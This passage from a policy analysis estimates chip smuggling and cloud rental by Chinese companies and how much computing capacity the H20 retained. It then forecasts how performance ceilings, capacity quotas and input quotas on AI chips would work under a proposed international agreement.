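| Epoch AI | Smuggled in 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000 to 1.29 million |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled in 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
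| ChinaTalk | Reached through data centres abroad | 1.03 million H100-equivalents | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The smuggling estimates differ less in the number of chips than in computing capacity. For 2025, Epoch AI's median is 280,000 chips and ChinaTalk's is 216,000, a difference of 30%. The difference grows to 54% in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS work, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

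In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds a discrepancy of more than $3 billion in trade statistics for 2024 and 2025. At the $16,800 per H100-equivalent that unrestricted buyers paid in early 2025, $3 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Because the data cover only part of the trade, this lower figure is consistent with the median but does little to confirm it.

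Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* cites analysts who claim that up to 1.5 million GPUs reached China. That is much higher than Epoch AI's estimate, whose 90% range for the number of chips through 2025 ends at 1.09 million. If the higher figure is right, the calculations below greatly understate the smuggled capacity.

Rented capacity is even harder to estimate, because cloud providers do not publish how much their Chinese customers use. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and considers a figure near the bottom most likely. The top of the range is roughly all the capacity available for commercial rent, so Chinese companies would have to outbid nearly every other customer to reach it.

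Renting barred chips was legal for most of this period. Tan noted in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (May 2026) that American law allowed Chinese companies to rent them even in data centres inside the United States. The Commerce Department did not begin to require licences for larger rental arrangements abroad until November 2026.

Tan writes that major Chinese technology companies seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk argues that communication delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training. Tan's account is more convincing, because most communication during training is between chips in the same data centre, and a delay of a fraction of a second between that data centre and Beijing hardly matters. Capacity scattered over many sites would still be harder to use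 for one large training run.

ChinaTalk's medians add up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China's total capacity. Smuggled and rented chips supply 52% of it, while the A800, H800 and H20 supply only about 13%. Grunewald (2026) similarly put smuggled and remotely accessed chips at almost half of China's AI computing capacity in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* in November 2026.

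### Capacity retention with smuggled and rented chips

This calculation is clearest for 2024, when Chinese companies could buy H20s all year. They bought H20s equivalent to about 144,000 H100s. If China had accounted for 20% of Nvidia's AI chip sales that year and bought the same mix of chips as other countries, it would have obtained about 726,000 H100-equivalents, or 908,000 at 25%.

Counting smuggled chips moves capacity from other countries to China but does not change these totals, because Nvidia's sales to those countries already include the chips. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS median into 103,000 H100-equivalents.

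| Smuggled capacity added in 2024 | H20s and smuggled chips together | Capacity retention (20% / 25% assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144,000 | 20% / 16% |
| CNAS median | 247,000 | 34% / 27% |
| Epoch AI, bottom of range | 208,000 | 29% / 23% |
| Epoch AI median | 303,000 | 42% / 33% |
| Epoch AI, top of range | 563,000 | 78% / 62% |

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips supplied more processing capacity than all the H20s sold that year and more than doubled capacity retention. CNAS itself estimates a smaller role for smuggling, with a median of 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 and a range of 1 to 40%. If CNAS's median is right, China must have obtained much more capacity from other sources than Epoch AI's figures for H20s and Huawei chips suggest.

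Assessing rented capacity requires a longer period because ChinaTalk estimates a total rather than annual additions. Over 2024 and 2025, Chinese companies would have bought about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at a 20% share of Nvidia's sales, or 3.1 million at 25%. Epoch AI's data end in October 2025, so these totals assume that Nvidia's sales continued at that month's rate through the end of the year. ChinaTalk's smuggling total for the two years is 452,000 H100-equivalents.

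| Sources counted, 2024 and 2025 | H100-equivalents | Capacity retention (20% / 25% assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| H20s | 215,000 | 9% / 7% |
| H20s and smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 667,000 | 27% / 22% |
| H20s and smuggled chips, Epoch AI | 875,000 | 35% / 28% |
| H20s, smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) and rented chips | 1,693,000 | 68% / 55% |
| H20s, smuggled chips (Epoch AI) and rented chips | 1,901,000 | 77% / 61% |

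The first row is lower than the 2024 result because H20 sales stopped in April 2025 while Nvidia's sales elsewhere kept growing. The last two rows probably overstate retention, because Chinese companies would have rented some capacity abroad even without the limits, to serve foreign users or to get capacity quickly. If they would have rented just as much, the 1.03 million H100-equivalents belong in the denominator too, and retention falls to 48% or 41% with ChinaTalk's smuggling figure, and to 54% or 46% with Epoch AI's. Actual retention is probably between these results and the table's, at roughly 40 to 75%.

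The uncertainty in the estimates themselves is even wider. With the denominator from the table, the low ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggling and ChinaTalk's range for renting give 45% or 36%, while the high ends give 146% or 117%. The limits could have left Chinese companies with more capacity than they would otherwise have had only if buyers had responded by spending far more. More likely, at least one of the highest estimates is wrong, or much of the renting would have happened anyway.

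These corrections exclude Chinese-made chips, some of which companies would have bought without the limits. They also matter less for memory bandwidth than for processing. The H20s sold to China had a combined bandwidth of about 5.8 million terabytes per second. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would have at most 3.7 million, if all were B200s. The rented capacity would have 3.2 million if it consisted of B200s, or 4.9 million if H200s. The H20 supplied about a tenth of the processing capacity in the last row of the table, but was probably the largest of the three sources of bandwidth.

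### Why other supply hides demand for the H20

Smuggling and renting raise the total capacity Chinese companies retained, but they lower apparent demand for the H20. A company that gets some H100s despite the ban has to replace only the rest, so its spending retention is lower than its diversion ratio to the H20.

For China in 2024, the correction starts with the 159,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling median. At the average price outside China that year, about $26,000 each, they were worth $4.1 billion. Chinese companies spent $11.7 billion on H20s, and would have spent $18.9 billion on Nvidia's chips at a 20% share:

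$11.7 billion ÷ ($18.9 billion − $4.1 billion) ≈ 80%

Without the correction, the result is 62%. At a 25% share, the correction raises the result from 50% to 60%. Rented capacity would raise these figures further, but no estimate covers 2024 alone.

If smuggling had been impossible, H20 sales would not necessarily have risen to 80% of the unrestricted level. The buyers of smuggled chips took legal and practical risks to get more processing performance, so they were probably the companies for which the H20 was the worst substitute. Some would have bought Huawei chips or done without. Spending retention would have stayed at 62% if none of them had switched to the H20 and risen to 84% if all of them had. At a 25% share, the range is 50% to 67%.

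The full range of 50 to 84% is a better estimate of how much spending the H20 would have retained if buyers had had no way to get barred chips. The estimate remains uncertain partly because China's share is assumed, and partly because we don't know what buyers who could get better chips would have done without them.

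## Applying the estimates to a global cap

A company in Shanghai that disliked the H20 could rent H100s in Malaysia or buy them from a smuggler. Under a global cap, the Malaysian data centre would face the same limit, and smugglers would have no unrestricted market to buy from. The best starting point for a forecast is therefore the estimate for buyers with no access to barred chips, who would still have spent 50 to 84% as much.

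The technical findings should apply well to a global cap, because an H20 runs models at the same speed in any country and any company can copy DeepSeek's workarounds for slow links between chips. Prices are less useful evidence, because Nvidia set them for a market that brought in about 13% of its compute revenue while it sold better chips elsewhere. China's import restrictions are not evidence of what would happen under a cap that Beijing had agreed to.

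### Three kinds of cap

Governments could cap AI chips in at least three ways:

- A performance ceiling would ban chips above a certain performance but let buyers have as many weaker ones as they liked.
- A capacity quota would limit the combined computing capacity of all the chips sold in a year and leave their design to the makers.
- An input quota would limit the materials that go into AI chips, such as silicon wafers or advanced memory.

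The American rules of 2022 and 2023 limited the performance of chips that could be sold to one country, China, so sales there are direct evidence only about performance limits. They are indirectly relevant to quotas, through what each chip costs to make and what it is useful for.

None of these caps would limit how long an owner runs a chip. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past advances researchers could have made under various caps, and it separates caps on hardware from caps on total operations over a period. Researchers under a hardware cap could run their machines for longer.

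### A forecast for a performance ceiling

The forecast below compares two ceilings. An H800-like ceiling slows the links between chips and leaves everything else alone. An H20-like ceiling cuts processing performance to 15% of an H100's but does not limit memory. The forecast assumes that:

- without a ceiling, the world would spend $100 billion a year on H100s at $25,000 each;
- the H800-like chip also costs $25,000, and buyers keep 80%, 90% or 100% of their spending;
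- the H20-like chip costs $12,000, and buyers keep 50%, 67% or 100%.

The 67% is the middle of the range for buyers with no access to barred chips. The results are proportional to spending. Epoch AI's sales table implies that the world spent about $170 billion on AI chips from October 2024 to September 2025, so readers can multiply the results by 1.7 to apply them to that year's market.

| Permitted chip | Case | Spending | Chips | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
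|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (no ceiling) | – | $100 billion | 4.0 million | 4.0 million | 13.4 million |
| H800-like | Low | $80 billion | 3.2 million | 3.2 million | 10.7 million |
| H800-like | Middle | $90 billion | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 12.1 million |
| H800-like | High | $100 billion | 4.0 million | 4.0 million | 13.4 million |
| H20-like | Low | $50 billion | 4.2 million | 0.62 million | 16.7 million |
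| H20-like | Middle | $67 billion | 5.6 million | 0.84 million | 22.3 million |
| H20-like | High | $100 billion | 8.3 million | 1.25 million | 33.3 million |

The H800-like ceiling would have little effect. If every company lost 15% of its processing power to moving data, as DeepSeek did, the low case would fall to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which is still two-thirds of the uncapped total.

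The H20-like ceiling would cut processing capacity by 69 to 84%, but memory bandwidth would be higher than without a ceiling, even in the low case. The ceiling would therefore largely achieve the aim of a government that wanted to slow the training of large models, but it might let companies run more copies of a finished model.

The H100 is a dated benchmark, so this comparison uses the mix of chips that buyers outside China bought in early 2025. At the prices they paid, $100 billion would have bought about 6.0 million H100-equivalents of processing capacity and 20.8 million TB/s of memory bandwidth. The middle H20-like case retains 14% of that processing capacity and 107% of that bandwidth.

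Growth in spending could undo much of the reduction. Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so a ceiling adopted now would apply to a market of perhaps $400 billion a year. At that level of spending, the middle case would supply about 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year, a little under half of what Nvidia sold worldwide in the year to September 2025. But supplying them would take 22 million H20-like chips, about five times the number of AI chips Nvidia sold in that year, and factories probably could not make that many.

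### What it takes to make an H20

Nvidia makes the H20 by disabling parts of an H100. The full die has 144 processor blocks. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the H20 uses 78 of them, while the fastest H100s use 132. The H20 has 59% as many blocks as those H100s but only 15% of their 8-bit performance, so each of its blocks must do 8-bit arithmetic at about a quarter of the rate of an H100 block.

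The H20 also needs a larger amount of advanced memory than the H100. This memory comes in stacks beside the processor. AI-HPC's *H200 Hardware Architecture* lists five stacks for the H100, with a total capacity of 80 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. Six such stacks would provide 96 gigabytes and 4.02 TB/s, almost exactly the H20's specifications, so the H20's faster memory seems to come from one extra stack.

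Downgrading the chip saves little in production costs. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 stock after the April 2025 restriction, and Epoch AI estimates that this stock amounted to 600,000 to 700,000 chips. That is about $2,700 to $3,200 in components per chip, or 78 to 91% of its $3,480 estimate for an H200.

Some H20s may have used dies with too many faults for an H100. Epoch AI estimates that only 50 to 85% of dies on the most advanced processes pass testing. Using the faulty dies would save silicon, but not memory or packaging (the step in which manufacturers join the memory and the processor), which Epoch AI considers the likely bottlenecks in 2024 and 2025.

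Making H20s therefore reduced the supply of chips for other buyers. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argues that every production slot used for an H20 could have gone to an H100 or a newer chip. Epoch AI's data support this for the winter of 2024–25, when the four largest American chip designers used 98 to 99% of the main type of advanced packaging. Nvidia sold about 688,000 H20s in those two quarters, with the combined computing power of 103,000 H100s. If packaging was the limit, Nvidia could have made 688,000 H100s instead.

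The same limit applies to the forecast. If factories could package only 4 million Hopper chips a year, the number in the uncapped case, buyers could get at most 4 million H20-like chips. These would provide 0.60 million H100-equivalents and 16 million TB/s of memory bandwidth. Spending more would only raise the price, to $16,750 per chip in the middle case and $25,000 in the high case. If memory were the tighter limit, the stacks for 4 million H100s would supply 3.3 million H20s, with a total bandwidth of 13.3 million TB/s, no more than the H100s would have had.

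### Which way the forecast is likely to be wrong

The forecast may be too high, mainly because the chip could cost more than it assumes. Khan and colleagues note that Nvidia accepted a lower profit on the H20 to stay in the Chinese market, where Huawei was competing for the same customers. A global cap at the H20's level would ban Huawei's Ascend 910B, whose TPP is more than twice the H20's, and Nvidia would have no better chip whose profits could subsidise a cheap one. If the H20-like chip sold for $25,000, the middle case would fall from 21% of uncapped processing capacity to 10%.

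Under a global cap, companies might also spend less than Chinese buyers did. ByteDance and Tencent were competing with American companies that had no limit on the chips they could buy, so they may have preferred overpaying to falling further behind. A company loses less by waiting when all its competitors face the same cap. But an AI service that makes money on H20s would still be worth expanding.

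Two other differences suggest that the forecast is too low. Chinese companies used both smuggled and rented chips, which reduced their need for H20s, and the forecast's middle case corrects for only part of that reduction.

The larger difference is design effort. Nvidia adapted an existing die for one small part of its market, whereas under a global cap every chip designer would try to make the most capable chip the threshold allows. Many more companies could also compete, since a chip with 15% of the H100's performance is easier to design than an H100. Competition could push the price towards the cost of production. At $6,000 per chip, the middle case would retain 42% of uncapped processing capacity instead of 21%.

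Google's purchases show that weak chips are not always poor value. In Epoch AI's table, Google's TPU v5e has about 20% of an H100's processing performance and cost Google about $2,700, or $13,600 per H100-equivalent, compared with $80,000 for an H100-equivalent bought as H20s. Google took delivery of about 1.45 million TPU v5e chips in 2024, about 50% more than the number of H20s Nvidia sold that year, although it was free to buy H100s. The comparison with the H20 overstates the TPU's price advantage, because Google pays its supplier's price while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's component cost for an H200 is $3,480 per H100-equivalent, so the larger chip is still much cheaper to make for the processing it provides.

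How much designers could gain under a global cap depends on whether it includes a density test like the American one. The H20 had to stay below 3.2 points of total processing performance (TPP) per square millimetre. At that density, matching the H100's TPP of 15,832 takes about 4,950 square millimetres of silicon, six times the area of the H100's own die. Without a density test, a maker could split the same design into smaller chips and sell more of them, using roughly the same total amount of silicon.

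The forecast is probably too high for the first year or two, because factories could not expand quickly and buyers would bid up the price. After that, it is probably too low because of new designs, especially if the cap had no density test.

### Why quotas would work differently

A company facing a performance ceiling can make up for weak chips by buying more of them. Under a global capacity quota, buying more weak chips can't raise the world's total capacity above the quota, because each H20 uses 0.15 H100-equivalents and leaves that much less for other chips. If the quota is a million H100-equivalents, buyers get a million H100-equivalents in total whether makers supply H100s or H20s.

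Buyers under a global cap would have little reason to choose H20s for training. Suppose permits to sell chips under the cap are so scarce that chipmakers pay $25,000 for each H100-equivalent. An H100 would then cost $50,000 and an H20 $15,750, but matching the H100's processing power with H20s would cost $105,000.

For inference, however, a quota that counts only operations would make the H20 more attractive. Each terabyte per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth would cost about $14,900 on an H100 and $3,900 on an H20. Relative to the H100's, the H20's price per unit of bandwidth would fall from 40% to 26%. A million H100-equivalents could be a million H100s with a total bandwidth of 3.35 million TB/s, or 6.7 million H20s with about 27 million TB/s. The American limit on Japanese cars had a similar effect.

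An input quota would discourage the H20 more, because the chip uses as much silicon as an H100 and more memory. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to show how many H100-equivalents each chip provides per 1,000 gigabytes of advanced memory.

| Chip | Memory per chip (GB) | H100-equivalents per 1,000 GB | TB/s per 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 | 1.6 | 42 |
| H100 | 80 | 12.5 | 42 |
| H200 | 141 | 7.1 | 34 |
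| B200 | 192 | 13.2 | 42 |
| B300 | 288 | 8.8 | 28 |

For each gigabyte of memory, an H20 provides the same bandwidth as an H100 but one-eighth of the processing power. Its large advantage in bandwidth per dollar came from its price and would disappear under a quota on memory. Nobody would have a reason to make H20s under such a quota unless another rule banned better chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American AI chip designers used about 10% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2025. Apple alone probably used more wafers of TSMC's newest generation than all four together. A general quota on such wafers would therefore fall mostly on phones and computers. The same four designers used about 90% of high-bandwidth memory and 87% of the main advanced packaging capacity, so a quota on memory or packaging would come closer to a quota on AI chips.

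If governments rationed advanced memory, manufacturers could still adapt by designing more chips that rely less on it. The quota would not count those chips' processing power. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes one such chip, Nvidia's Rubin CPX, which has 60% of the 4-bit processing performance of the company's R200 but only a tenth of its memory bandwidth. This is almost the reverse of the H20, which has high memory bandwidth but limited processing power.

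Buyers would also stockpile inputs if they saw the limit coming. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, nearly six months after its plans leaked. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so this was enough for about 1.75 million chips, more than four times Huawei's estimated 910B shipments in all of 2024.

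### What existing proposals would limit

Most published proposals for an international agreement would limit how much computation a company may use to train a model, and control chips mainly to enforce that limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a critical threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would set limits on computation and lower them as algorithms improved. Lowering the limits addresses a weakness of any fixed cap on chips, which is that companies could still learn to train better models on the same hardware.

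*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which only two include production caps and five include restrictions on bandwidth or latency. If those restrictions only slowed the links between chips, as the 2022 rule did, DeepSeek's experience suggests that skilled engineers would recover much of the lost performance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². New chips would have to go to monitored facilities, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop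 making AI chips.

Scher and colleagues count chips in H100-equivalents. Their draft requires monitoring for any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of processing performance or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total in 16 H100s. They chose this threshold partly to make illegal training on unmonitored clusters impractical. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴.

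The memory test makes a large difference for the H20:

| Chip | Most chips allowed by the processing test | Most allowed by the memory test | Bandwidth if only processing counted (TB/s) | Bandwidth with both tests (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 54 | 54 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 | 77 | 43 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 | 424 | 52 |

If the cap counted only processing power, someone could run 106 H20s without monitoring and have eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. The memory test lowers the limit to 13 H20s, which have about the same bandwidth as the 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues added the test to stop people from splitting illegal training among many small clusters, but it also closes the gap in the export limits that let Nvidia sell 1.5 million H20s.

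The American rule of November 2026 on rented capacity has no such test. Its threshold is about 47 times the draft's, and the largest H20 cluster it exempts has eight times the memory bandwidth of the largest H100 cluster it exempts.

### A unit and an exemption line

These results favour a unit that counts each chip by its processing performance or its memory, whichever is larger relative to an H100. An H20 has 1.2 times the memory of an H100, so it would count as 1.2 H100-equivalents instead of 0.15. In the earlier example, where permits cost $25,000 per H100-equivalent, bandwidth on an H20 would then cost 70% as much as on an H100, up from 26%. Memory capacity is a fairly good stand-in for bandwidth here, since the H20, H100 and B200 all provide about 42 TB/s per 1,000 gigabytes.

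For processing, TPP is a safer basis than 8-bit operations. According to Khan and colleagues, a server with eight B300s does three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8. A unit based on 8-bit operations would not count the extra 4-bit performance, so chipmakers could keep adding it without using more of the quota. TPP takes the highest score across all bit lengths, which would make the B300 count for 50% more than its 8-bit score alone.

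The exemption should depend on how much hardware an owner has in one place or networked together, not on each chip's performance. The 2023 rule exempted chips below a certain score, and Patel and colleagues described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" with the H20. An exemption by product type would be no safer, as the 2026 rush for workstation cards suggests. The draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, with its memory test, avoids both problems because it applies to any chips that can train or run AI models. Leaving out consumer GPUs, as Koopmanschap and Barten do in their analysis, could open a similar gap.

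There is a good case against counting memory. Scher and colleagues themselves consider processing speed the most important specification and say that memory matters less for training. Many supporters of a cap want to keep existing AI services running. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the draft, would permit inference on existing systems because they are not catastrophically dangerous. A chip like the H20 would suit that policy well because it is good at running models and bad at training them. Counting it as 1.2 H100-equivalents would make permitted services more expensive and do little to prevent forbidden training.

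That argument depends on separating training from inference, which has become harder. The Institute for Progress points out that developers now use inference to generate training data and in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by practising tasks. It therefore recommended adding memory bandwidth to the American export limits. *The Closing Window* also accepts that even small clusters would need monitoring if they could run catastrophically dangerous models. The draft's threshold might be too high for that. A single H20 server can hold all of DeepSeek's R1 and is well under the memory limit, so a dangerous model of the same size could run there without monitoring. Governments should count memory if they expect such models, but processing performance alone is the better unit if they only want to stop large training runs.

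The low exemption line is also open to objection, because inspectors may be unable to enforce it, and it would then mainly constrain those who comply voluntarily. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. If a site's power use scales with that of its chips, a 10-megawatt site could instead hold about 17,500 H20s, which together would have a quarter of the processing performance of the H100s but twice the memory bandwidth. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of under 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find.

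Tracking new chips is more promising because three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory and TSMC dominates advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring these few factories would be enough to control new supply, even for small quantities. An input quota would rely mostly on this monitoring. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technology that is not yet reliable enough, such as meters built into chips to record how much computation the chips do.

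Even a well-enforced quota would apply only to new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide stock of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Chinese companies kept using their A800s and H800s after the 2023 ban, and owners everywhere would do the same under a global cap. For the first few years, the cap's effect would depend as much on finding existing chips as on the unit used to count new ones.
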